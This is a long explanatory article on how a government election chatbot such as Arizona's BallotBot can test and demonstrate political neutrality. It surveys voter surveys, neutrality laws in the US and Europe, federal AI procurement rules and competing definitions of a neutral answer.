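# How an official election assistant can measure and show its political neutrality

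## What an official election assistant is and why people doubt its neutrality

An election assistant is an AI service, run or paid for by a public body, that answers voters' questions about an election or referendum. Voters ask it procedural questions about how, when or where to register or vote. Some also ask integrity questions about whether the election is honest, such as whether mail ballots are open to fraud. The office that offers the assistant has to give supporters of opposing parties equally accurate and helpful answers, and has to show that it does so to people who may not trust the office. This is unusually hard in the United States because the official in charge has often won the post as a party's candidate.

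The Arizona Secretary of State's Office launched an updated version of its assistant, BallotBot, in July 2026. It is available on two state websites at all hours, in English and Spanish. It covers registration and its deadlines, early and mail voting, ballot tracking, voting places and their hours, election dates, voter identification and general procedure. When the answer depends on the county, it directs users to the county election office. The secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, is a Democrat who won the post in a partisan election in 2022. The post was on the ballot again in 2026, while the updated BallotBot was in use.

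### How an assistant produces an answer

Most people picture an assistant that lets them type anything. At its core is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions in ordinary language. Suppose a voter in Phoenix types "Is it too late to get a mail ballot?" Before the question reaches the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it. This contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer only about Arizona elections, recommend no candidate, and send people to the county when the rules differ. In a step called retrieval, the software then searches a chosen collection, perhaps the office's web pages and procedures manual, for passages that match the question, and adds the best of them. The model uses all of this text to produce an answer one word or word fragment at a time, usually with some chance in the choice of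 each. The same question can therefore get different wording on different days, and a small change in the question can lead to a different answer.

Slant is a systematic difference in answers that favours one party, candidate or side of an issue. It can enter at any of these points. The model may have picked up a leaning from its training text, the person who wrote the system prompt may have used a loaded term without noticing, or the collection may contain only one side's account of a dispute.

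BallotBot's users cannot type; they tap options from a menu, and "Something else" brings up a phone number and an email address, according to StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections*. StateScoop pointed out that a tool this limited does not need AI. The Arizona secretary of state's office did not answer an email asking why it had used the technology or which platform BallotBot runs on, so outsiders cannot tell whether a language model writes any of the replies or staff wrote them all in advance.

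The menu has large advantages for neutrality. If staff wrote the replies, a reviewer from each party can read every one before launch. Reviewers cannot check every reply to free text, because nobody can list everything that voters might type. A user who can only pick from a menu also cannot mention a party, which removes one way for supporters of two parties to get different answers. The drawback is that a voter whose question is missing from the menu may be left at night with only the phone number of an office that opens in the morning. All the topics that Arizona announced are procedural, so a voter worried about fraud in mail voting finds no obvious place to ask. Leaving such questions out is a decision by the office, and a distrustful voter may suspect a motive behind it.

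### Why offices build their own

Fontes justified BallotBot by saying that voters often have questions outside business hours. Voters can already ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, but few did so about the 2026 elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of the 5,273 US adults in a mid-October Pew Research Center survey were using chatbots for information about the elections. According to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or mail voting. That last group, about 3% of all adults, asked the kind of thing that BallotBot covers. The breakdown is based on 427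 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points.

Use may well grow. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans now use chatbots daily for some purpose. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, though they may not all do so. The 8% also probably excludes many people who never open a chatbot but read the AI summary above their Google results.

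*AI and Elections* (2026), from States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested how accurately ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries answer standard voter questions by checking their factual claims against official state websites. In September and October 2025, the researchers asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were in six swing states. They collected 497 answers and found errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they asked a wider set of questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, including questions on polling places, mail ballots, candidates and vote counting. They found no factual errors in the 402 answers.

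That is a real improvement, and on a broader set of questions. It is somewhat smaller than it looks, because in early February Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with bare lists of links, and a list of links contains no sentence that could be wrong. Many of the correct answers were also incomplete:

| What States United measured, early 2026 | ChatGPT | Google AI, written summaries |
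|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that mentioned the state's election website | 39.4% | 55.6% |
| Answers on governor's races that left out declared candidates | 88.9% | 44.4% |

Google never recommended the state's website in its lists of links. Arizona's race for governor had at least nine declared candidates, and every written answer about it was incomplete. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of all 3,481 links and was the main source on candidates. Only one part of the study addressed even treatment. The researchers compared a private browser window with a Google account that had a history of visiting election-sceptical sites, to see whether the account would get different information. They received all 79 answers from that account after Google changed its format, so they could not separate the effect of the account from that of the change, and they had no written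 answers from the account to examine for framing.

A clean result on standard questions also does not cover everything voters ask. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

An election office with its own assistant can avoid several of these problems. The office chooses which documents the assistant draws on, and it is the first to know when a deadline it administers changes. It also knows which state its voters live in. Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, explained in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that someone who asks a chatbot about Harrison County without naming the state may get the rules for a Harrison County in one of seven other states. Limiting the assistant to documents the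 office has chosen also gives some protection from campaigns. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit advocacy group, described in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* how campaigns now format their material so that AI models will pick it up when they search the web.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee any of this. According to StateScoop, New York City's chatbot gave wrong or misleading answers on many issues, and then-mayor Eric Adams defended it by saying "you can't stay in a lab forever."

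### Confidence in elections follows the winner

Better sources do little to reassure a voter who distrusts the election office itself. After the Democrats took both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, just 52% of Republicans trusted that votes had been counted accurately, according to a University of California San Diego poll reported in NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026). Fewer than half of Republican voters called the elections free and fair, compared with 66% of all Americans. More than 80% of Republicans had been confident in the count after Donald Trump won in 2024. Similar polling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 22% were confident after he lost in 2020.

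Democrats' trust in elections also changes with the results. For States United's *Survey*, YouGov polled the same 1,222 Americans shortly before and shortly after the 2026 midterms. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. Researchers call this the winner effect, and it can close the gap between parties entirely. *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections*, from the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections, reports that Trump's and Kamala Harris's supporters differed widely in their trust in elections on the eve of the 2024 election, and that the gap was gone after Trump won.

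Winning and losing explain only part of the change in confidence. UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 11,406 eligible voters taken around the new year. Confidence in an accurate national count had already dropped from 77% to 60%, falling 17 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents. So more than half of the roughly 30-point Republican fall between 2024 and 2026 seems to have come months before the party lost the midterms. Thad Kousser, who co-directs the San Diego center, told NPR that in an ideal world the swing would be closer to 10 points.

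Voters are more confident about what happens to their own ballot. Shepard, Daniller and Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that nearly all voters who had backed Democratic candidates were confident that their own vote was counted accurately, as were 81% of those who had backed Republicans. This is more encouraging for an election office, because its assistant deals mostly with the voter's own registration and ballot. But because of the swings in trust, an office that surveyed trust in its assistant in October and again in late November could record a large change among one party's supporters without having changed any of the assistant's answers.

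### Whether partisan officials skew elections

People suspect US election officials of bias partly because of how Americans choose them. Thompson (2024), a review of the research, reports that 84% of the nearly 2,900 US counties that run their own elections either elect the responsible official in a partisan election or have a partisan official appoint one. These officials choose polling places, maintain the voter list, buy equipment and process mail ballots, and they could use any of these tasks to make voting easier for some people than for others. Few other advanced democracies choose election officials this way. Election experts who rated the impartiality of election officials placed the United States 31st among 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

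Thompson and two colleagues tested whether the suspicion is right. Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2023), in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, gathered the results of 5,880 elections for county clerk, their shorthand for the local official who runs elections, in 1,313 counties and 21 states from 1998 to 2018. A plain comparison of Democratic and Republican clerks would mislead, since places that like Democrats elect Democratic clerks and Democratic presidents alike. The researchers therefore concentrated on clerk races that ended almost in a tie. Which party gets 50.1% in such a race is close to chance, so the counties on either side of the line should otherwise resemble each other. If clerks help their party, its share of the next presidential vote should jump at that line. (Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.)

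They found no such jump. They estimated the advantage at less than 0.4 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Turnout and election policies were also similar.

Thompson's review adds evidence from North Carolina, where the governor's party holds a majority on every county election board. Researchers compared 2012, when Democrats controlled the boards, with 2016, when Republicans did. The boards moved the polling places of about 16% of their own party's voters and 15% of their opponents'. An older study shows how easily a pattern can be mistaken for bias. In 1992 the state's Republican-run boards appeared to favour voting equipment that helped their party, but most had been using it since before 1984, when Democrats controlled the boards.

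The evidence has limits that matter for an election assistant. Three of the four estimates by Ferrer and colleagues could reliably detect an advantage of 1.7 points, but they could have missed a smaller one that still decided a close race. The average would also hide large-scale cheating by a few officials. The study covers past county clerks, whereas BallotBot belongs to a state official. One restraint Thompson lists is that a single county has too few voters to swing a statewide race, which doesn't apply when one office writes the answers for a whole state. The research gives good reason to doubt that American election officials routinely tilt elections, but it doesn't show whether any particular assistant's text is neutral.

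### Slant, perceived slant and proof

Arguments about a service like BallotBot often confuse slant, perceived slant, and proof that a sceptic can check. Slant is a property of the answers, and testers can look for it. Perceived slant is the slant that readers say they see, whether or not a test finds any; partisans often see neutral text as hostile to their side. The third is evidence of fair treatment that a distrustful outsider can examine or reproduce without having to trust the office.

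Two voters might each type a question to a county assistant about how to fix a rejected signature on a mail ballot, and both might happen to mention volunteering for a party.

- **Slant alone:** the Democrat gets step-by-step instructions and the Republican gets a phone number. Each sees only one polite reply, so neither complains, and the office publishes nothing.
- **Perceived slant alone:** both get the same instructions, but the page carries the name of a Democratic clerk, and Republicans tell a pollster that the service favours Democrats. The office has no records to show them.
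- **Proof alone:** both get the same instructions and nobody suspects otherwise. The office has published its test questions and the answers, and lets anyone put the same questions again.

These problems therefore need different remedies. Rewriting the answers would not help the clerk whose answers were already equal, and a poll showing that everyone is content would not reveal the Republican who got only a phone number. BallotBot's menu lets a sceptic of either party open every option and save every reply. But the sceptic cannot be sure that the next voter to tap the same button will see the same words without knowing what produces the replies.

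## The neutrality rules official communications must follow

Courts and legislatures set rules for how officials may address voters long before any election office ran an assistant. Most of these rules concern brochures, newsletters and websites, and few mention AI, but they apply to an assistant because a public body pays for it and is responsible for its answers. With some adaptation, an office can turn each rule into a check that an assistant passes or fails.

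### California's line between informing and campaigning

American courts tend to ask first who paid for a communication. Sam Stanson sued the director of California's parks department, alleging that he had authorised spending more than $5,000 of public money to promote a $250 million park bond issue on the 1974 ballot. In *Stanson v. Mott* (Tobriner, 1976), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an agency may not spend public funds on a campaign unless the law authorises the spending in "clear and unmistakable language", but may spend them to give voters a fair presentation of the facts.

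The court treated bumper stickers, posters and broadcast spots as clearly campaigning, and a fair answer to a citizen's request for information as clearly legitimate. For anything in between, a judge has to look at the "style, tenor and timing" of the material. The court's example came from the Madera school district, whose trustees bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day before an election. In it, they announced in capital letters that a classroom emergency existed and listed reasons the district needed money, but never asked anyone to vote yes. California's attorney general still found the spending improper in 1960.

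The Supreme Court of California upheld the test in *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009). Residents of Salinas had proposed Measure O, which would have repealed a tax that brought in about $8 million a year, 13% of the city's general fund. The council voted on which facilities and services it would cut if the repeal passed. Staff then published the list on the city's website, in a one-page handout and in the newsletter sent to every resident. Supporters of the repeal argued that the city had taken sides by leaving out their case that it could save the money elsewhere.

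They lost because the judges found the content factual, the tone moderate and the channels ordinary. People had to seek out the website and the handout, and the newsletter was a regular quarterly issue. The judges wrote that the city would have been campaigning if it had posted the closures on large billboards. They also held that a city may state an opinion on a measure and need not give the other side space on its own website.

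This mostly helps an election assistant, because it replies to people's questions. It becomes a problem when the assistant volunteers material. Suppose a Salinas voter asks where to drop off a ballot, and the assistant gives the address and then warns that two libraries will close if Measure O passes. The voter did not request the warning, and it arrives just before the vote. A tester can check for this by asking only procedural questions and searching the replies for any mention of a measure, candidate or party.

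The test is harder to apply to an assistant's output as a whole. A judge can read a newsletter from start to finish, but an assistant may write thousands of replies that nobody reads together. Each reply could be dry and factual, yet the replies about one measure could focus on its drawbacks and those about another on its benefits. Testers have to ask the same questions about both measures to find that pattern.

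California's campaign regulator later wrote the court's test into its own rules and applied it to the city of Hanford. Twelve days before a 2022 vote on Measure F, a county sales tax, Hanford enclosed a "fact sheet" with utility bills sent to about 18,150 residents. All eleven bullet points argued against the tax, and "NO Measure F" appeared four times. The mailing cost $1,958.39, and the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2025) lists four violations with a maximum penalty of $20,000.

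The regulator's ban on mailings covers only tangible items, so it would not apply to a chat reply. Its broader reporting rules count spending on software, programming and staff time, and they treat an agency as a campaign committee once it spends $1,000 on communications that urge a particular result. If an assistant told people how to vote, its office could therefore have to file campaign reports.

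The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that an office's communications were neutral. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which campaigns against tax increases, complains that since the Salinas ruling a city can ask a judge to throw out such a lawsuit early and then recover its legal fees from the people who sued. Some residents with a reasonable complaint will not sue because of that risk.

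### Impartial wording in Arizona

Arizona, where BallotBot operates, has a rule that is stricter as written. The Arizona Legislature's *16-192. Use of state, special taxing district resources to influence elections* bars state bodies from using public resources to influence an election and lists software and web pages among those resources. The Arizona Legislature's *11-410. Use of county resources or employees to influence elections* places a similar ban on counties. An opinion by the Arizona Attorney General quotes the statutory definition of influencing an election as supporting or opposing a candidate or measure "in any manner that is not impartial or neutral."

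Another law, the Arizona Legislature's *19-124. Arguments and analyses on measures; cost; submission at special election*, requires the legislative council, a body that includes the leaders of both chambers, to write an impartial analysis of every ballot measure. The state's courts have therefore had to decide what "impartial" means. The secretary of state mails the analyses to voters' households in a pamphlet. Supporters and opponents can file arguments of up to 300 words, which appear separately from the analysis.

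King (2025), in *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro*, went through the analyses that the Arizona Supreme Court had rejected over the years. They make a useful catalogue of how a text with no open advocacy in it can still lean:

- In 1994 the council wrote that the state constitution stopped people from controlling civil lawsuits. The provisions in question covered only suits over death and injury, and the council had left out one provision that the measure would change.
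- In 2000 it wrote that local governments had "extensive" authority over development and that new laws had "expanded" their powers. The court took these words as an attempt to persuade readers at the outset that the measure was unnecessary.
- In a case decided in 2013, it called a proposal a "tax increase" several times without explaining that the new tax equalled a temporary one and would begin only when that one expired.

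The tax example is the most instructive for an assistant because the phrase was literally true, and the court objected to the missing context. A reviewer can apply this as a test by failing any answer about a ballot measure that omits a fact in the source that would change how a reasonable voter understands the answer.

The 2025 opinion shows the limits of such review. In 2024 voters were to vote on a constitutional right to abortion. The council's analysis described existing law using the statute's term, "unborn human being", but the campaign for the measure wanted "fetus". Axios (2024) reported that Republicans controlled the council and that abortion rights advocates thought the wording was meant to confuse and scare voters. A trial judge agreed that the phrase was "packed with emotional and partisan meaning" and ordered a neutral term. The Supreme Court reversed the order, with two of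 its seven justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the council had quoted the statute exactly and described the measure accurately.

The majority asked only whether reasonable people could conclude that the council had met the legal requirements, which is an easier test to pass than whether it had found the most neutral words. An assistant could pass it by quoting the statute and still seem partisan to half its readers. Paraphrasing carries a legal risk, since the council had departed from the text of the law in several of the rejected analyses. Language models paraphrase constantly and tend to add adjectives like "extensive". An Arizona office would be safer if its assistant quoted the operative words, named the law they came from, and explained them without adding description.

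### The Hatch Act covers people

The Hatch Act is a federal law that restricts political activity by public employees. It covers civilian employees of the federal executive branch other than the president and vice-president, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which enforces it. Under the U.S. Code's *Political Activity of Certain State and Local Employees*, it also covers state and local employees whose main job is connected with an activity that federal loans or grants at least partly fund. Even a relatively minor connection is enough, according to the Office's *State, D.C., or Local Employee Hatch Act Information*, but a clerk with no role in a federally funded activity is not covered.

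Covered state and local staff may not use their official authority to affect the result of an election, or pressure colleagues to give to a party. They may still do many political activities in their own time, including giving campaign speeches. The ban on running for partisan office applies only to employees whose whole salary comes from federal funds. Elected officials are exempt from that ban, but not from the ban on misusing an office. A covered secretary of state could run for re-election but could not use the office's equipment, including an election assistant, to support the campaign.

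A Hatch Act case has already involved an AI tool. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (August 2026) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs employee who had run for a state legislature. The Office alleges that the employee used a government-licensed copy of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to make flyers for that campaign and helped four other campaigns while on duty or in the federal workplace.

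The law is poorly suited to finding slant in a model, because it depends on what a person did and why. A staff member who slipped a line favouring the boss into the system prompt would probably breach it, but a leaning that nobody in the office knew about probably would not. A check against the law should therefore examine the office's records of who can edit the system prompt and the document collection, who made each change, and who approved it. It also makes sense to ask the assistant about the official who runs the office and that official's opponent, and to look for campaign slogans in either reply.

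### The Unbiased AI Principles

Only one set of the American rules covered in this section directly concerns the politics of language models. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

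Truth-seeking means a model truthfully answers requests for facts or analysis, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

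Under that last exception, a developer can comply by disclosing an ideological judgment, for example by disclosing the system prompt that contains it. An election office cannot rely on disclosure. If its assistant recommended one party's candidates, the office would still be campaigning with public money, even if the assistant said so on the first screen. The word "intentionally" also leaves out slant that nobody planned.

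Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, and his memorandum of December 11, 2025 has the number M-26-04. Whenever an agency asks for offers of a language model, it must request at least four things from the vendor:

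- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, usually including how the developer trained it, its known risks and its test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for enhanced disclosures, and Vought noted that public-facing models may call for them. These disclosures cover the system prompt, filters that block certain outputs, attempts to provoke biased answers, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign, state or local regulator, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is to give the model matching requests from opposite political sides and compare the answers. A reseller that has added its own instructions or filters to the model may have to disclose those too. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's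 weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the new policies had to give staff who use a model a way to report violations. The memo does not require a separate channel for the public. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to the contract so they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, a vendor that doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time must pay the cost of removing the model. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

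These rules don't bind state or county election offices, because the order defines an agency as a federal executive or military department, an independent federal establishment or a wholly owned federal corporation. A state office can still use the rules, and a vendor that sells to the federal government may already have prepared the documents.

### A contract clause from the Department of Energy

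For anyone who borrows these rules and wants something more concrete than the two principles, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) provides a full contract clause. The clause applies when AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying, but it does not yet apply to the large management contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories.

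The clause sets a firmer standard than Trump's order. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The duty concerns how the system behaves by default, so a contractor cannot defend a slanted model by showing that nobody meant to slant it. Contractors must also:

- test for systematic bias with question sets that the government has approved, including prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible
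- check compliance again every year
- give written notice before a change that is likely to affect accuracy or neutrality
- fix any material bias that the government finds, at no extra charge.

If the contractor misses the deadline for a fix, the department can withhold payment, switch off parts of the system, record the failure for future buyers or end the contract.

For an election office, the requirement that vendors give notice before changes may be the most valuable of these. Without notice, a vendor could replace the underlying model in October, and the office's September test results would no longer apply to the system voters use.

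The clause has two weaknesses as a model for election offices. Contractors run the tests and give summary results to the government on request, so the public may never see the results. The clause also sets no numerical threshold for when a difference between answers counts as systematic, so a Democratic and a Republican official could read the same results and disagree about whether the contractor had passed.

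### Criticisms of the federal rules

A common objection to Trump's order is that it takes a side. It calls DEI one of the most destructive ideologies in AI and gives no example from the political right. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The best reply is that the later documents are worded more neutrally. Vought left the words "such as DEI" out of his statement of the neutrality principle, and the Energy Department's clause protects any party or viewpoint, so a conservative bias would breach it as much as a liberal one. That wording does less to change whether people see the rules as biased. A county that announced it was following the president's rules against "woke AI" would probably lose the confidence of many Democrats before the assistant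 had answered any questions. The county would do better to copy the Energy Department's clause without using the phrase "woke AI".

Others doubt that the rules will change much. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the memo bans no particular model and that many developers already publish some of the required information. Agencies need apply the guidance to image tools only "where practicable", even though the order criticized image generators that changed the race of historical figures. But the firm says vendors should take the rules seriously, because breaking a material term can lead to termination, exclusion from federal contracts or liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. One argument for restraint is that if the White House had listed correct answers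 to political questions, it would have been dictating the views of every model the government buys.

Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology and purchasing executive, told Federal News Network that he welcomed the memo because it gives agencies grounds to ask vendors harder questions. He also asked how anyone could audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and what would justify ending a contract for a vendor's fault. The Energy Department's clause addresses part of this with approved question sets and deadlines for repairs, but the missing threshold is still a problem.

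### Rules in Britain, Ireland and Germany

Some European rules are tighter, particularly close to a vote. In Britain, the Local Government Act 1986 forbids councils to publish material that appears designed to affect support for a political party. Under a 2011 code, English councils should also keep their publicity objective and even-handed and take special care before elections. The Cabinet Office's pre-election guidance requires civil servants to be even-handed when candidates of different parties ask for information. An assistant can fail that requirement by giving one party's volunteer a full answer and another party's volunteer only a link.

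For the last 28 days before a referendum held under Britain's Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, ministers and most publicly funded bodies may not publish material about the arguments. They may still give information to people who specifically ask for it and publish details of how the poll will run. An official assistant could therefore probably answer a voter's question about the arguments lawfully, but not show an unprompted banner about them in the chat window. An office could check for unprompted material by opening the assistant during those 28 days, typing nothing, and recording everything it displays.

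Ireland's Supreme Court based its rule on equality between voters. In *McKenna v. An Taoiseach*, it ruled in November 1995 that the government had acted unconstitutionally by spending public money to promote a yes vote in the divorce referendum. Ministers could campaign, but taxpayers on the no side should not have to fund their campaign. In 2012 the court applied the principle to a government booklet and website on a children's rights referendum. The government had presented them as information, but two days before the vote the court found that much of the text was not fair, equal and impartial. Leaving out the words "vote yes" would therefore not be enough to show that an Irish office's communications are neutral.

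Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derives the government's duty of neutrality from the right of parties to equal opportunities. In 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that was planning a demonstration against Chancellor Angela Merkel. The court ruled against Wanka in 2018, holding that a minister may correct false statements and defend the government's work but must remain objective and may not use state resources to retaliate against a party. In 2022 the court ruled, by five votes to three, that Merkel had breached the same duty. On an official trip to South Africa, she had called it unforgivable that a state premier had won office with AfD votes, and the government had published her remarks on its websites.

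Senior judges split in the Merkel case over how far the neutrality duty extends to political leaders. The duty is easier to apply to an assistant, because an assistant has no party role in which it could speak more freely and its operator presents every reply as official. A German reviewer could give the assistant a false claim from each party and check that it corrects the claim without judging the party that made it.

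The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has collected similar standards in two non-binding codes of good practice. Under its code on elections, authorities should be neutral between parties and candidates. Under its code on referendums, authorities may take a position, but public money should not fund a one-sided campaign, and voters should receive balanced information.

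### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier duties on high-risk AI systems, including those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A service that only explains registration, deadlines and polling places does not appear to be high-risk under this provision, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Accidental slant would be a serious fault but would not by itself change that purpose.

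The boundary is less clear for an assistant that helps people choose how to vote. An AI version of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, an official questionnaire that compares a user's opinions with the parties' positions, would be much closer to the boundary. A persistent campaign to raise turnout might be too, depending on whether "voting behaviour" includes the decision to vote. An office that wants to stay outside the category should write down a purely informational purpose and make sure its publicity and its assistant match it. A tester can ask the assistant for a voting recommendation in several ways. The written purpose is hard to defend if the assistant gives one.

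A high-risk system needs, among other things, risk management, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. The Act originally applied these duties to election systems from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to December 2, 2027. An office whose service might count as high-risk should check the consolidated law before relying on the later date. Since August 2026, regardless of the postponement, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

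### Facts that hurt one side

Under all of these rules, an assistant should not tell people how to vote, but the rules differ on accurate answers that would help one side. For example, a voter might ask what the city will close if a tax repeal passes, when the council has already voted to close two libraries.

Under the Salinas ruling, the assistant can name the libraries without saying more. In a separate opinion by Justice Carlos Moreno, two of the judges expressly rejected limiting officials to undisputed facts, since anyone could then silence them by disputing something. Arizona's decisions on ballot analyses would allow the same facts but call for any context that changes their meaning, such as the fact that the council could still reverse its vote. The Irish decisions make a publicly funded list of one side's harms much riskier. Under the federal truth-seeking principle, the assistant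 should answer accurately and acknowledge any uncertainty.

The rules disagree partly because they are meant to prevent different things. California's judges were worried about governments spending public money on campaigns, and they accepted that a council has opinions. The Irish court wanted the state to treat both sides of a referendum equally when it spends public money. An assistant has to satisfy the law where it operates, but an office with distrustful voters has reason to go beyond the Californian minimum. Its assistant could name the two closures, state that they come from a council vote, and link to the official arguments on both sides. Refusing to answer would be a poor compromise, because it would keep a relevant fact from voters and please whichever side the fact hurts.

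The table turns the rules into checks. Passing a check is evidence that the assistant follows the idea behind a rule, but a lawyer would still have to confirm how the rule applies locally.

| Rule | Conduct it forbids | Matching test for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| California, public money | Campaigning at public expense, judged by style, tenor and timing | Ask procedural questions close to the vote. Fail if a reply volunteers material on a measure, candidate or party, or urges a vote. |
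| Arizona, use of resources | Using software or web pages to support or oppose a side in a way that is not impartial | Ask the same questions about each side. Fail if accuracy, detail or tone differs without a factual reason. |
| Arizona, ballot analyses | Advocacy, loaded description and misleading omission | Compare each answer with the text of the law. Fail if it adds a loaded word or drops context that changes the meaning. |
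| Hatch Act | Covered staff using official authority to affect an election | Inspect the record of changes. Fail if anyone can alter the system prompt or sources alone, or if a change serves a campaign. |
| Unbiased AI Principles, federal agencies only | Buying models with untruthful answers or hidden partisan judgments | Request the system prompt and the bias tests. Fail if the vendor withholds them or leaves a reported violation uncorrected. |
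| Department of Energy clause | Default answers that favour or disfavour a party or viewpoint | Run approved prompt pairs every year and after each material change. Fail if differences exceed a limit that the office set beforehand. |
| UK, before a referendum | Unrequested official material on the arguments in the last 28 days | Open the assistant and type nothing. Fail if it displays anything beyond how the poll will run. |
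| Ireland, McKenna | Spending public money on one side of a referendum | Ask what a yes and a no would each mean. Fail if one answer argues and the other only describes. |
| Germany, state neutrality | Using official resources to attack or favour a party | Enter a false claim from each party. Fail if a reply leaves the error standing or criticises the party itself. |
| Venice Commission codes, not binding | Official partiality in elections and one-sided public campaigns in referendums | Ask for the case for and against a proposal. Fail if only one side gets a proper account. |
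| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Running a system meant to influence votes without the required safeguards, once those duties apply | Ask for a recommendation in several ways. A reply that gives one calls for a fresh legal assessment. |

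## Deciding what counts as a neutral answer

An office cannot test for neutrality until it has written down what a neutral answer is. The law supplies only part of the definition, because most of the rules describe conduct to avoid. Research doesn't supply the rest. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Only a Little to the Left* that work on the politics of language models still has no general definition of political bias. Without a written definition, each tester will decide alone what counts as neutral while grading, and testers will probably decide differently.

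### Five definitions and where each one fails

Equal treatment is the easiest definition to test. Two voters who make matching requests from opposite political sides should get equally accurate, helpful, detailed and polite answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this uniform neutrality and writes it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the system M gives nearly the same answer to request x whether the background information about the user is K or L. An election office can use K and L for two parties but not for two counties, because drop boxes and opening hours differ between counties.

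An assistant can pass a test of equal treatment by treating everyone equally badly, for example by giving Democrats and Republicans the same wrong deadline. The measure that Faulborn and colleagues use has a related gap. For left-wing statements, they subtract the share a model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. They do the same for right-wing statements, then subtract the left figure from the right one and halve the result, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement from both sides scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so it counts as unbiased. This is a sensible way to study whether a model has an ideology, but an election assistant could also score zero by telling one voter that mail ballots are safe and another that they are riddled with fraud.

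A second definition of neutrality is accuracy, whichever side benefits. It rules out the two-faced assistant, but it doesn't settle which true facts belong in an answer. Arizona's "tax increase", for example, was literally true but still misleading. Accuracy also doesn't help when a voter asks whether a new tax is worth paying, because no document contains the correct answer.

Giving each side equal space works when the two sides disagree about values or predictions. When they disagree about a fact that someone has checked, equal space produces false balance. It gives a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one the same standing, so the reader concludes that the evidence is evenly split. Somebody also has to decide how many sides there are, which is hard in a race with nine candidates.

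An office can try to avoid these problems by having the assistant refuse political questions. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal highly for safety, clarity and fairness but poorly for usefulness and user control. They warn that refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model which refuses only one side's requests is biased overall. Changing the subject is also risky. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools currently get 30%, some readers would take that as approval of the figure.

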